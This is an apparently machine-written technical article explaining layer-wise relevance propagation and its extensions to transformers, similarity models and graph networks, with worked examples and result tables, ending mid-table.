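# Klaus-Robert Müller's extensions of relevance propagation to transformers, similarity models and graph networks

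## What relevance propagation is and why it had to be extended

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a method for explaining individual predictions of a neural network. It starts from the network's output, such as the score for "rooster" on a photograph, and passes that score backward through the layers until every input feature (here, every pixel) has a share of it. This share is the feature's relevance, and a heatmap shows the relevance of all the pixels. Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced the method for image classifiers in July 2015, in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*.

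Klaus-Robert Müller, a machine-learning researcher at the Technische Universität Berlin, wrote that paper with five co-authors. Between 2020 and 2022, he and several co-authors extended LRP to three kinds of model that the original rules did not handle well. Similarity models score how alike two inputs are. Graph neural networks take in a set of connected nodes, such as the atoms of a molecule. Transformers are the architecture behind current language models. Two of the extensions also change what receives a score. The one for similarity models scores pairs of features, and the one for graph networks scores whole paths through the graph.

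### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Much of the case for LRP comes from models that get the right answer for a reason unrelated to the task. Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a Berlin horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic. In 1907, Hans was found to be reading his examiner's body language (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020, *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*).

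In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), with Müller as last author, describe a machine version of Clever Hans. They compared two image classifiers trained on the PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs, an older model built on Fisher vectors and a deep neural network. Both had excellent test accuracy on horses. In the LRP heatmaps, the deep network's relevance lay on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector model's lay mostly in the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures carry a source tag. The tags had gone unnoticed in the dataset of 9,963 images.

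The team then cut the tag out of horse images, which lowered the Fisher vector model's score significantly and left the deep network's almost unchanged. Pasting a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector model's prediction from "car" to "horse". These edits are better evidence than the heatmaps because they test the explanation against the model's behavior.

The deep network also used a shortcut, recognising aeroplanes partly by the padding at the image border, which for aeroplane pictures is mostly plain blue. The team found this by clustering the heatmaps automatically, having missed it when inspecting them by hand. Another network, trained to play Atari Pinball, reached a high score by nudging the virtual table so that the ball repeatedly crossed the same switch, and the heatmaps showed that the flippers played no part. A more recent review, *Unmasking the Clever Hans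 effect in AI models*, lists comparable shortcuts in medical imaging, where models pick up hospital identifiers, and in large language models, which pick up patterns in the prompt.

Test accuracy revealed none of the shortcuts that Lapuschkin's team found. Müller and his five co-authors write that without the ability to explain decisions, "we can merely monitor behavior and apply performance measures." They also acknowledge that a heatmap, which gives each pixel a score, is a reduced form of explanation. A full explanation would trace the whole causal chain from input to output, and none was available.

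### Splitting a score

An ordinary network layer computes each neuron's output by multiplying the activations below it by weights and adding up the results. LRP uses the same connections in reverse. Write aⱼ for the activation of neuron j in the lower layer, wⱼₖ for the weight from j to neuron k above it, and Rₖ for the relevance that neuron k already holds. The basic propagation rule gives neuron j

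Rⱼ = Σₖ ( aⱼwⱼₖ / Σᵢ aᵢwᵢₖ ) · Rₖ

Relevance propagation starts at the top of the network, where the relevance is the output score. It then moves down through the layers, dividing each neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. An input's contribution is its activation times the connecting weight. Each lower neuron's relevance is the sum of the shares it receives from the neurons above.

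A neuron with inputs 1 and 2, weights 3 and −1, and no bias outputs 3 − 2 = 1. The basic rule assigns 3 to the first input and −2 to the second, because the first raised the output and the second lowered it. If the neuron were in the middle of a network and had a relevance of 0.4, the inputs would receive 1.2 and −0.8. The same arithmetic runs at every neuron, so a complete explanation takes about as much computation as one backward pass through the network.

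The shares 3 and −2 sum to 1, the output. LRP requires the total relevance to stay the same at every layer, a property called conservation. Anders and colleagues compare it to Kirchhoff's laws for electrical circuits. In practice it holds only approximately, because some relevance goes to each neuron's bias term (a constant added to its sum) and can't be attributed to any input feature.

Conservation alone does not determine how to divide the output among the inputs. Bach and colleagues show this with a deliberately bad rule that divides the output in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. For the neuron above, this rule assigns 0.6 to the first input and 0.4 to the second. The sum is correct, but the second input appears to support an output that it reduced.

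The basic rule also produces noisy heatmaps in deep networks, because positive and negative contributions largely cancel. Two variants address this. The ε-rule adds a small number ε to the denominator, which damps neurons whose inputs contradict one another but loses some relevance. *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Montavon, Binder and colleagues, 2019) introduced the γ-rule, which gives extra weight to positive contributions. It replaces each weight wⱼₖ with wⱼₖ + γwⱼₖ⁺, where wⱼₖ⁺ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. With γ = 1, the weight 3 becomes 6 and the weight −1 stays the same. The contributions are then 6 and −2, which total 4, so the shares are 6/4 = 1.5 and −2/4 = −0.5.

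| Way of splitting an output of 1 | First input | Second input | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| Absolute size of contributions | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |
| γ-rule, γ = 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| γ-rule, γ growing without limit | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ε-rule, ε = 1 (far larger than usual) | 1.5 | −1 | 0.5 |

Nothing in the neuron makes one row the correct one, so the user has to choose γ, and usually chooses different rules for different depths. *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, a chapter Müller co-wrote with Samek, Arras and others, recommends the basic rule only for simple functions such as the very top layers of an image network, and the γ-rule for the convolutional layers further down. Sarpong and Commey's 2026 survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, states more generally that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method."

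### Gradient × Input and deep Taylor decomposition

The simplest member of the LRP family needs no special rules at all. Gradient × Input multiplies each input xᵢ by the derivative of the output with respect to it, xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ. For the example neuron the derivatives are 3 and −1, so the scores are 3 and −2, exactly what the basic rule gives. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, put the connection in general form. For a layer with inputs xᵢ and outputs yⱼ, the chain rule of calculus turns Gradient × Input into a propagation rule:

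R(xᵢ) = Σⱼ (∂yⱼ/∂xᵢ) · (xᵢ/yⱼ) · R(yⱼ)

This is useful for diagnosis because one can add up the relevance above and below each layer of a network and see where the two totals differ.

Gradient × Input is easy to run because every deep-learning library computes derivatives, but the noise in those derivatives carries over into its explanations. In deep networks, gradients "shatter", becoming larger, more erratic and less informative with every added layer. The γ-rule is largely meant to avoid this problem.

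Deep Taylor decomposition provides the theory behind such rules. A Taylor expansion approximates a function around a reference point, and its first-order terms assign each input a share of the change in the function's value from that point. A good reference point is very hard to find for a whole deep network. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015) therefore applies the expansion to one neuron at a time, because each neuron's function is simple.

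For the example neuron, the reference must be a point where the output is zero. The basic rule corresponds to the origin, (0, 0), and the γ-rule with γ = 1 corresponds to (0.5, 1.5), where the output is 3 × 0.5 − 1.5 = 0. The actual input, (1, 2), is 0.5 higher in each coordinate, and multiplying these differences by the weights 3 and −1 gives the γ-rule's shares, 1.5 and −0.5. This reference is closer to the input than the origin is, which Samek and colleagues count as an advantage of the γ-rule because it compares the input with something similar.

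To expand a neuron's relevance, the theory relies on one approximation, that the relevance equals the neuron's activation times a constant. This is exact at the output. In earlier layers the "constant" also depends on the activations, and the chapter's only justification is that two nested sums dilute the dependence. This gives a reason to expect the approximation to be decent, but doesn't prove it.

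### Testing an explanation

No one knows the true relevance of a pixel in a real photograph, so researchers test indirectly whether a heatmap is good or merely plausible. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015), which Müller also co-wrote, proposed a perturbation test. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) describes a version for pixels. Researchers rank the pixels by relevance, then set them one by one to zero or a random value, starting with the most relevant, and record the model's score for the class after each change. If the ranking is faithful, the score should fall quickly. It should hold up if they remove the least relevant features first, and rise fast if they start from an empty input and add the most relevant features first.

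The 2015 comparison found that, on three large photograph collections, LRP outperformed sensitivity analysis, which scores a pixel by the size of its derivative, and deconvolution, an earlier backward-pass method. The team used LRP's settings from the original paper without tuning them, which strengthens the result. But all five authors had also written the LRP paper, and they compared LRP with only two other methods.

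Whatever settings are used, the test can't separate the effect of missing evidence from the effect of an unfamiliar input. A photograph with several hundred blacked-out pixels is unlike anything in the training data, so the model's score may drop for either reason. Sarpong and Commey list such perturbations among the common failure modes of attribution methods. Building an input up from nothing has the same problem, which is worst at the start.

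The test also uses only the order of the features. For the example neuron, the basic rule and the γ-rule both rank the first input ahead of the second, so the test cannot distinguish them, although one assigns −2 to the second input and the other −0.5. Methods often disagree about the order, however. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and others of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

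### Where the original rules run out

All of these rules assume layers that add up contributions. Layers that multiply their inputs together are harder to handle. LRP is fast, but it depends on the structure of the network, so every new type of layer needs its own rule. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025), one attempt to reduce the need for new rules, describes a version that works on the graph of elementary operations that deep-learning software already records for computing gradients.

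Samek and his co-authors illustrate it with the function f(x, y) = x · y, where "x and y only matter jointly". If x is 0.5 and y is 4, the output is 2. Gradient × Input assigns 0.5 × 4 = 2 to x and 4 × 0.5 = 2 to y. The total is 4, twice the output, so conservation fails.

This problem first came up with LSTMs, an older kind of network for text and time series, in which "gates" with values between 0 and 1 multiply a signal. Researchers proposed three ways to divide the relevance between the gate and the signal. If the gate is 0.5, the signal is 4 and the relevance is 2, the first rule assigns all of it to the signal, the second splits it in proportion to the two values (about 1.78 to the signal and 0.22 to the gate), and the third gives each of them 1. All three conserve relevance. In the experiments that Samek and colleagues review, the first rule did clearly better on standard LSTMs, perhaps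 because a gate only controls how much of the signal gets through and carries none of the content. A more radical option is to credit the 2 to the pair instead of dividing it.

Müller and his co-authors have used both answers. In 2017 he and three co-authors proposed giving all of the relevance to an LSTM's signal and none to its gate. *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (Eberle, Büttner and colleagues, March 2020) introduced BiLRP, which assigns relevance to pairs of features, one from each input. It uses pairs because a similarity score depends on the two inputs jointly. For example, a wheel in one photograph contributes to the score because it matches something in the other.

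In June 2020, Schnake, Eberle and colleagues introduced GNN-LRP in *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks*. Each layer of a graph network uses the graph's connections to mix a node's features with those of its neighbours. A score for each node in the first layer therefore does not show whether the node matters by itself or through its connections. GNN-LRP instead scores walks, which are sequences of connected nodes that run through the layers.

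The transformer paper appeared in July 2022 and assigned relevance only to single features. In a transformer, the attention mechanism weights words by numbers it computes from those same words, and a normalization step divides activations by their own spread. Ali and colleagues found that these two components break conservation. They restored it by treating the attention weights and the divisor as constants while computing the explanation, much as the best LSTM rule treats a gate.

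Müller's role differed from paper to paper. Sebastian Bach was the lead author of the 2015 LRP paper, and Müller was one of its three corresponding authors. In Berlin, Oliver Eberle led the work on BiLRP and Thomas Schnake led the work on GNN-LRP. Müller and Grégoire Montavon were joint corresponding authors on both papers. The transformer paper was a collaboration with Lior Wolf's group at Tel Aviv University. Ameen Ali of that group was lead and corresponding author, and Müller was one of six authors, four of them from Berlin.

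The stated aims changed less than the methods. In the graph paper, Müller and his co-authors want to learn something new from a trained model and to check that it has avoided Clever Hans behaviour. The similarity paper warns that a similarity measure chosen for its performance on a stand-in task may rely on meaningless patterns, which every model built on it then inherits. The transformer paper gives the example of recruiting software, where an employer would want to know whether a model discriminates against a protected group.

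## Transformers: holding attention weights and normalization constant

A transformer represents its input as tokens (usually words, pieces of words or image patches), each a vector of numbers. Most of its layers add up weighted contributions, which the ordinary propagation rules handle. Ali and colleagues found that the two components that break conservation are the attention head and a normalization layer called LayerNorm.

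### The attention head

An attention head replaces each token's vector with a weighted average over all the tokens. To compute the output yⱼ, it gives every token xᵢ a score qᵢⱼ, which measures how well that token matches a "query" derived from the token at position j. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total, which produces positive weights pᵢⱼ that sum to 1. The output is

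yⱼ = Σᵢ xᵢpᵢⱼ

A token therefore affects the output in two ways, as part of the average and through the weights. Gradient × Input counts both. Ali and colleagues prove that the total relevance below and above the head then satisfies

Σᵢ R(xᵢ) + Σⱼ R(x′ⱼ) = Σⱼ R(yⱼ) + 2 Σⱼ Covⱼ(q, x) · ∂f/∂yⱼ

where x′ⱼ is the token that supplies the query and Covⱼ is the covariance of scores and tokens under the weights for output j. Relevance is conserved only if the last term is zero. That is unlikely, because the head computes the scores from the tokens and the two tend to vary together.

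Take a head with two tokens that are single numbers, ln 3 (about 1.099) and 0. The query is 1 and each score is the token times the query, so the scores are also ln 3 and 0. Exponentiating them gives 3 and 1, so the weights are 0.75 and 0.25 and the output is 0.75 × 1.099 = 0.824. If this output is the score to explain, Gradient × Input assigns 1.050 to the first token, 0 to the second and 0.226 to the query. The total is 1.277, which exceeds the output by twice the covariance of 0.226. (The proof assumes that scores and tokens average zero under the weights. They don't here, but the equation still holds.)

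Holding the attention weights constant turns the head into an ordinary linear layer with weights pᵢⱼ, so the basic LRP rule applies:

R(xᵢ) = Σⱼ ( xᵢpᵢⱼ / Σₖ xₖpₖⱼ ) · R(yⱼ)

In the example, the first token receives a relevance of 0.824, and the total relevance equals the output. The query never receives any relevance because it affects the output only through the attention weights, which are held constant.

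### LayerNorm

LayerNorm keeps activations in a steady range by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation:

yᵢ = (xᵢ − E[x]) / √(ε + Var[x])

Here ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Under Gradient × Input, the total relevance below the layer is

Σᵢ R(xᵢ) = (1 − Var[x] / (ε + Var[x])) · Σᵢ R(yᵢ)

With a variance of 1 and ε = 0.00001, about a hundred-thousandth of the relevance passes back through the normalization step, a loss that Ali and colleagues call a "relevance collapse". This happens because the sum of the Gradient × Input scores measures how the output responds when all the inputs grow in proportion, and even doubling them leaves the output almost unchanged.

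Holding the divisor constant leaves only the subtraction of the mean, which is linear, so the basic rule applies again:

R(xᵢ) = Σⱼ ( xᵢ(δᵢⱼ − 1/N) / Σₖ xₖ(δₖⱼ − 1/N) ) · R(yⱼ)

where N is the number of values averaged, and δᵢⱼ is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. For inputs 3 and 1, the mean is 2, the variance is 1 and the outputs are very nearly 1 and −1. If the first output is the score to explain, the rule assigns 1.5 to the first input and −0.5 to the second, which sum to 1. Gradient × Input assigns almost nothing to either.

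In the paper, N is the number of tokens, so the formula averages one feature over the whole sequence. LayerNorm in a language model usually averages over the features of one token instead, which requires a different N but the same fix.

Users don't have to code either formula, because deep-learning libraries have a function (`detach()` in PyTorch) that makes the gradient computation treat a value as fixed. They apply it to the attention weights and LayerNorm's divisor, then run ordinary Gradient × Input. The model's prediction does not change, and the explanation takes no longer than before because there is less to differentiate. Later papers call the method CP-LRP, for conservative propagation.

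### The 2022 tests

Ali and colleagues tested the rules on nine datasets: two of film reviews, three of tweets, two of dialogue, one of handwritten digits turned into graphs, and BACE, a set of molecules. They compared the rules with Gradient × Input and several methods based on attention weights. The strongest of these was Generic Attention Explainability, which Lior Wolf, one of Ali's co-authors, had helped develop a year earlier.

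Their main perturbation test started from a text of blank tokens and restored the words in order of relevance. The score is the area under the curve of the model's probability for the correct class, so a higher score is better. For molecules, they added atoms to an empty graph.

| Method | SST-2 (film reviews) | IMDB (film reviews) | BACE (molecules) | Hate speech (tweets) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
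| Generic Attention Explainability | 0.821 | 0.872 | 0.675 | 0.762 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.847 | 0.920 | 0.646 | 0.772 |
| Attention rule only | 0.855 | 0.911 | 0.645 | 0.797 |
| LayerNorm rule only | 0.907 | 0.935 | 0.702 | 0.829 |
| Both rules | 0.908 | 0.939 | 0.707 | 0.838 |

Using both rules gave the best score on all nine datasets, but most of the gain came from the LayerNorm rule. The attention rule alone did slightly worse than Gradient × Input on IMDB and BACE. It contributed more in a second test, which removed the least relevant words first and measured how much the output changed. On SST-2, the error fell from 2.10 for Gradient × Input to 1.78 with the LayerNorm rule and 1.56 with both.

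The team also checked directly whether relevance was conserved. With both rules, the relevance scores summed to roughly the model's output, apart from small losses that the team attributes to bias terms. With Gradient × Input on the digits, the sums were almost anticorrelated with the output.

Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* that the 2022 implementation had no LRP rule for the activation functions in the feed-forward layers that alternate with attention. They credit a 2023 paper led by Oliver Eberle with the first version for a complete transformer.

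Ali and colleagues also used the method to look for gender bias in DistilBERT, a small language model that others had trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They explained the difference between the two outputs and collected the relevance of every name in the reviews. Relevance was distributed similarly for male and female names. The names that pushed most strongly towards "positive" were mostly Western and male, such as "lee", "barry" and "coen", while "chan", "saddam hussein" and "castro" pushed most strongly towards "negative".

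The usual way to look for such bias is to insert different names into a template sentence. The team avoided this because artificial sentences may be unlike anything in the training data. But they also did not swap names in the real reviews, so the relevance scores are unconfirmed, unlike the horse heatmaps, which were confirmed by cutting out the source tag. They attribute the high rank of "sally jesse raphael" to Raphael typically being a male name, which is a guess.

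### Whether to explain the attention weights

The main objection to CP-LRP came from other LRP researchers, including Wojciech Samek, a co-author of the original LRP paper. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi et al., 2024) acknowledges that CP-LRP improved explanations considerably, but argues that stopping relevance at the softmax leaves the central problem unsolved, which is how to apply LRP to a nonlinear operation. In the two-token example, the frozen weight of 0.75 determines how much the first token contributed, but CP-LRP does not explain why the token received that weight.

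AttnLRP sends relevance through the weights as well. Where the head multiplies weights by tokens, half of the relevance goes to each. The weights' half then passes through the softmax by a first-order Taylor expansion:

R(qᵢ) = qᵢ · ( R(pᵢ) − pᵢ Σₖ R(pₖ) )

The query and the token then each receive half the relevance of the score that compares them. In the example, the token and its weight receive 0.412 each. The softmax rule turns the weight's 0.412 into 0.113 for the score, and the query and the token each get half of that. The table gives the results, with totals calculated from unrounded figures.

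| Method | First token | Second token | Query | Total (output 0.824) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | 1.050 | 0 | 0.226 | 1.277 |
| CP-LRP | 0.824 | 0 | 0 | 0.824 |
| AttnLRP | 0.469 | 0 | 0.057 | 0.525 |

AttnLRP loses over a third of the relevance here. Arras and colleagues confirm that its softmax rule does not conserve relevance, but they consider the loss defensible. A softmax gives positive weights even when all its inputs are zero, so part of its output behaves like a bias term, and bias terms also absorb relevance in LRP. They show that AttnLRP needs no special software, since detaching half of each product gives the same relevance scores. Their version ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the original.

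Achtibat and colleagues report that AttnLRP outperformed earlier methods on language models such as LLaMa 2 and Mixtral 8x7b and on vision transformers. Two later comparisons with CP-LRP found more mixed results.

Arras and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the AttnLRP paper, compared AttnLRP with CP-LRP on a task in which a language model chooses between the singular and plural form of a verb. A good explanation should point to the verb's subject, so they checked whether the subject was among the two most relevant tokens in about 29,000 natural sentences. For BERT-base, an older Google model, it was in 77.5% of cases with AttnLRP and 68.8% with CP-LRP. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, the figures were 88.4% and 69.0%. CP-LRP did better on GPT-2 small, with 73.8% against 70.5% for AttnLRP, and also on the largest GPT-2. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the result depends on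 the model family. The test also assumes that a model which picks the right verb form used the subject to do so, which might not be true of a Clever Hans model.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared CP-LRP and AttnLRP with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output falls when one token is removed and require a separate run of the model for each token. On BERT-base and the SST film reviews, the correlation with leave-one-out was 0.52 for CP-LRP and 0.22 for AttnLRP. On IMDB, whose reviews are longer, CP-LRP's advantage nearly disappeared, with correlations of 0.26 and 0.25. When the team switched individual layers from AttnLRP's treatment to CP-LRP's, the correlation improved most for the middle and later layers. The team attributes AttnLRP's weaker agreement to its Taylor expansion, which describes only small changes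 in the attention scores, while removing a token changes them a lot.

You and your colleagues compared AttnLRP and CP-LRP by measuring the gap between the perturbation curves for removing the least relevant tokens first and removing the most relevant first, where a larger gap is better. AttnLRP did better on SST (0.83 to 0.79), and CP-LRP did better on IMDB (6.75 to 6.36). Ranking the IMDB tokens by their leave-one-out scores gave a gap of only 3.14. In a long review, many words carry the same sentiment, so removing any one of them changes little. Agreement with leave-one-out is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is good, at least for long texts.

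In the two-token example, CP-LRP and AttnLRP also miss the effect of the second token, assigning it 0 even though its leave-one-out score is −0.275. Removing that token raises the output from 0.824 to 1.099, because the first token then gets all the attention.

### The order of multiplication

You and colleagues also found a formal flaw in AttnLRP's equal split. Take f = x₁x₂x₃ with inputs 2, 3 and 4, so the output is 24. If the network multiplies x₁ and x₂ first, the rule assigns 12 to x₃ and 12 to the product x₁x₂, then splits the product's share equally between x₁ and x₂. The scores are 6, 6 and 12. If the network multiplies x₂ and x₃ first, they are 12, 6 and 6. The function is the same, but the explanation depends on how it is implemented, which violates a requirement called implementation invariance.

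To test whether this matters in a trained network, the team built a small digit classifier with attention but no softmax, so they could change the order of multiplication without changing the function. AttnLRP's scores under the two orders had a correlation of 0.79. A standard transformer has a softmax between the two multiplications, which rules out this reordering, so the experiment shows that the flaw is real but not how much it affects the models people use.

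Leave-one-out assigns 24 to each of the three inputs, whatever the order, since setting any of them to zero removes the whole output. Those scores sum to 72, so no method that conserves relevance can reproduce them, and a researcher has to decide which property matters more. CP-LRP avoids the equal split by giving all the relevance to one factor, but the function x₁x₂x₃ does not require that choice either.

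### Conservation against localization

*HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) extends LRP to vision transformers that shrink the image grid in stages. It uses CP-LRP's attention rule because that rule retained 0.82 of the relevance in the paper's comparison, while AttnLRP's retained 0.29. On ViT-B, a standard vision transformer, HiLRP was less accurate than AttnLRP at locating objects. The most relevant pixel lay on the object in 70% of images with HiLRP and 78% with AttnLRP. Of the seven other transformers tested, HiLRP did better on five and AttnLRP on two. HiLRP also has further rules of its own, so these scores do not isolate the effect of the attention rule.

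The same experiments show why localization can't replace a check on conservation. When the team applied AttnLRP to a model called PVT without adding rules for its grid-shrinking layers, the relevance summed to zero, but the most relevant pixel still lay on the object in 80% of images. The cause was the collapse that Ali and colleagues had found in LayerNorm. It occurs without an error message if the rule is missing from a single normalization layer, so HiLRP's software stops when it detects such a layer. HiLRP doesn't fully conserve relevance either. At the pixel level, its relevance sums to between 13% and 77% of the output, depending on the model.

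*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes another method that, like CP-LRP, keeps the attention weights and LayerNorm's statistics fixed. In a localization test on ViT-B/16, 71.1% of its relevance fell inside the object, compared with 64.4% for AttnLRP. Letting ordinary gradients through the attention block lowered its figure to 62.4%. But AttnLRP did best in a test that removed the most relevant pixels and measured the fall in the model's score. Neither treatment of the softmax is better on every measure, and users who need scores that add up to the prediction have the clearest reason to prefer CP-LRP.

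### Relevance for positions

Both methods also leave out word order. Attention by itself ignores the order of the tokens, so transformers add information about each token's position. In *Revisiting LRP* (2025), Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, a Tel Aviv group that again includes Wolf, argue that this information should receive its own share of the relevance.

Older transformers add a position vector to each token's vector before the first layer. The basic rule can divide relevance between the two. If the token contributes 0.6 and the position 0.2 to a sum of 0.8, a quarter of the relevance belongs to the position. An explanation that reports only the token's share therefore breaks conservation.

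Many newer models, including LLaMA, instead rotate the queries and keys (the vectors that the head compares to compute scores) by an angle that depends on position. Relevance can reach these rotations only through the attention weights. CP-LRP holds those weights constant, so it assigns no relevance to the positions. Bakish and colleagues therefore built their method on AttnLRP. The need to assign relevance to positions is probably the best practical argument for sending relevance through the softmax.

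They tested it on LLaMA 2 7B, fine-tuned to classify IMDB reviews. In the test that adds the most relevant words first, the score rose from 0.779 with AttnLRP to 0.796, and an error measure fell by 14.5%. For LLaMA 3 8B without fine-tuning, the score rose from 0.365 to 0.377 on multiple-choice questions and from 0.559 to 0.562 on next-word prediction. On LLaMA 2, relevance from positions alone scored 0.771, nearly as high as AttnLRP, so the positions carry usable information.

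Some of the improvement may come from how the method combines scores. It keeps only positive contributions from each layer, so the final scores no longer sum to the output. Without this step, the LLaMA 2 score was 0.759, below AttnLRP's. The paper also reports a 51% reduction in error for the smaller Tiny-LLaMA, but its table shows that this figure is for the version that uses positions alone. The full method reduced the error by 39%. On image models, the new method did worse than AttnLRP in three of six tests that removed the most relevant patches first.

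### Finding circuits in language models

Besides explaining inputs, the transformer rules are used in mechanistic interpretability, where researchers look for circuits, the internal components of a model that produce a particular behaviour. A standard method, activation patching, replaces one component's activation with its value from a different prompt and measures the change in the output. This tests cause and effect directly but needs a separate run for every component. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying each change in activation by a gradient, but noise in the gradient carries over into the estimates.

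Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, replaced that gradient with the coefficient that LRP uses to pass relevance back to the component. The estimate for a component n is

(activation of n on the other prompt − activation of n on the original prompt) · ρₙ

where ρₙ is the LRP coefficient, computed on the original prompt. The method needs two forward passes and one backward pass, the same as attribution patching.

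They tested RelP on 100 pairs of prompts about two people, one of whom gives the other an object, where the model has to name the recipient. The prompts in each pair swap the two names. For eight language models, they measured how closely the estimates from RelP and attribution patching correlated with the results of activation patching. RelP improved on attribution patching most for the outputs of the feed-forward layers, where the correlation rose from 0.006 to 0.956 in GPT-2 large and from 0.195 to 0.992 in GPT-2 small. RelP did better in 23 of 24 comparisons. The exception was the attention outputs of GPT-2 small, where its correlation was 0.962 and attribution patching's was 0.979. RelP was least accurate on Qwen2-7B, the largest Qwen model tested, with correlations between 0.55 and 0.62.

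In a second experiment, the team searched for the circuit behind subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a very small language model. RelP's circuits reproduced the model's behaviour about as well as those found with Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients over several steps (ten here) and needs correspondingly more computation.

These tests are stronger than most in this field because activation patching measures the effect of changing a component. However, they support only part of the 2022 proposal, because the RelP experiments used the LayerNorm rule and rules for other layers but not the attention rule. They let ordinary gradients pass through the attention weights instead.

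## Similarity models: relevance for pairs of features

Search systems use similarity models to match queries with documents, and face-identification systems use them to find the closest picture in a database. In these models, a neural network φ turns each of two inputs into a list of numbers called its representation. The similarity score is the dot product of the two representations, y(x, x′) = ⟨φ(x), φ(x′)⟩, which multiplies them entry by entry and adds the results.

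### Why the score belongs to pairs

In the simplest case, φ multiplies its input by a matrix W. Let W have the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). The inputs x = (1, 2) and x′ = (3, 1) then have the representations (3, 2) and (4, 1), so the score is 3 × 4 + 2 × 1 = 14. Multiplying out the dot product gives one term for each pair of features:

Rᵢᵢ′ = ⟨Wᵢ, Wᵢ′⟩ · xᵢ · x′ᵢ′

where Wᵢ is column i of W.

| | x′₁ = 3 | x′₂ = 1 |
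|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1 | 3 | 1 |
| x₂ = 2 | 6 | 4 |

The four terms sum to 14, and each depends on both inputs. Gradient × Input assigns 4 and 10 to the features of x, and 9 and 5 to those of x′. These are the row and column totals of the table, so together they count the score twice. The totals also don't show how much each pair of features contributes. For example, 6 of the 10 assigned to x₂ comes from its pairing with x′₁.

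### From second derivatives to BiLRP

A deep network can't be multiplied out like this. As a baseline, Eberle and colleagues use second derivatives, in a method they call Hessian × Product:

Rᵢᵢ′ = xᵢ · x′ᵢ′ · ∂²y/∂xᵢ∂x′ᵢ′

The formula comes from a Taylor expansion around a point close to zero. All terms for single features vanish there if scaling an input by a positive factor scales its representation by the same factor. Rectifier networks without bias terms, whose neurons pass on positive sums and output zero otherwise, have this property.

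Hessian × Product is the counterpart of Gradient × Input for pairs. Like Gradient × Input, it is noisy in deep networks, and multiplying two noisy explanations makes the noise worse. For the earlier neuron, with inputs 1 and 2, weights 3 and −1 and an output of 1, comparing the input with itself gives a score of 1 × 1 = 1. The basic rule's shares, 3 and −2, produce pair scores of 9, −6, −6 and 4. The γ-rule's shares with γ = 1 are 1.5 and −0.5, which produce 2.25, −0.75, −0.75 and 0.25. Both sets sum to 1, but the basic rule's scores are much larger and mostly cancel.

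BiLRP therefore applies the γ-rule to pairs. It passes relevance from each pair of neurons (k, k′) to the pairs (j, j′) in the layer below:

Rⱼⱼ′ = Σₖₖ′ ( aⱼaⱼ′ρ(wⱼₖ)ρ(wⱼ′ₖ′) / Σᵢᵢ′ aᵢaᵢ′ρ(wᵢₖ)ρ(wᵢ′ₖ′) ) · Rₖₖ′

where ρ(w) = w + γw⁺. Eberle and colleagues derive the rule from a second-order version of deep Taylor decomposition. Setting γ to zero gives Hessian × Product.

Applied directly, the rule needs a number for every pair of neurons, or 100 million for a layer of 10,000. But the fraction is the product of two ordinary LRP fractions, one for each input, so the two inputs can be handled separately until the end:

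BiLRP(x, x′) = Σₘ LRP(φₘ, x) ⊗ LRP(φₘ, x′)

Here φₘ is entry m of the representation, and the outer product ⊗ multiplies every score for one input by every score for the other. In the linear example, the first entries of the two representations are 3 and 4. LRP divides them into (1, 2) and (3, 1), whose outer product is 3, 1, 6 and 2. It divides the second entries, 2 and 1, into (0, 2) and (0, 1), whose outer product adds 2 to the last pair. The total is again 3, 1, 6 and 4.

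Explaining one comparison takes 2h LRP passes when the representation has h entries. At layer 31 of VGG-16, the image classifier used in most of the team's experiments, the representation of a 128 × 128 pixel photograph has 8,192 entries, so one comparison would take 16,384 passes. The team reduced this to 200 by adding a random projection that compresses the representation to 100 entries. Strictly speaking, this explains the compressed model's score.

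BiLRP conserves relevance exactly in rectifier networks without biases. Hessian × Product does too, so the case for BiLRP rests on its lower noise.

### Known answers and photographs

To test this, Eberle and colleagues wrote a function that counts the matches between two sequences of six digits, and trained a small network to reproduce it almost perfectly. A good explanation should connect the matching digits. Hessian × Product came fairly close but added spurious negative scores. BiLRP removed most of these and agreed best with the true matches. The best γ was small but not zero, and the team used 0.09. Real photographs have no true matches to tune γ against. For VGG-16, the team used a γ of 0.5 in the lower layers, falling to 0 at the top.

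They then asked which VGG-16 layer gives the best similarity model for other kinds of image. In face pictures, relevance at layer 31 was mostly limited to the eyes or the nose, while at layer 17 it covered more of the face. This suggested that the top layer had become too specialised for its original task. To check, the team trained a linear classifier on each layer's activations and measured its accuracy.

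| Dataset | Layer 5 | Layer 10 | Layer 17 | Layer 24 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
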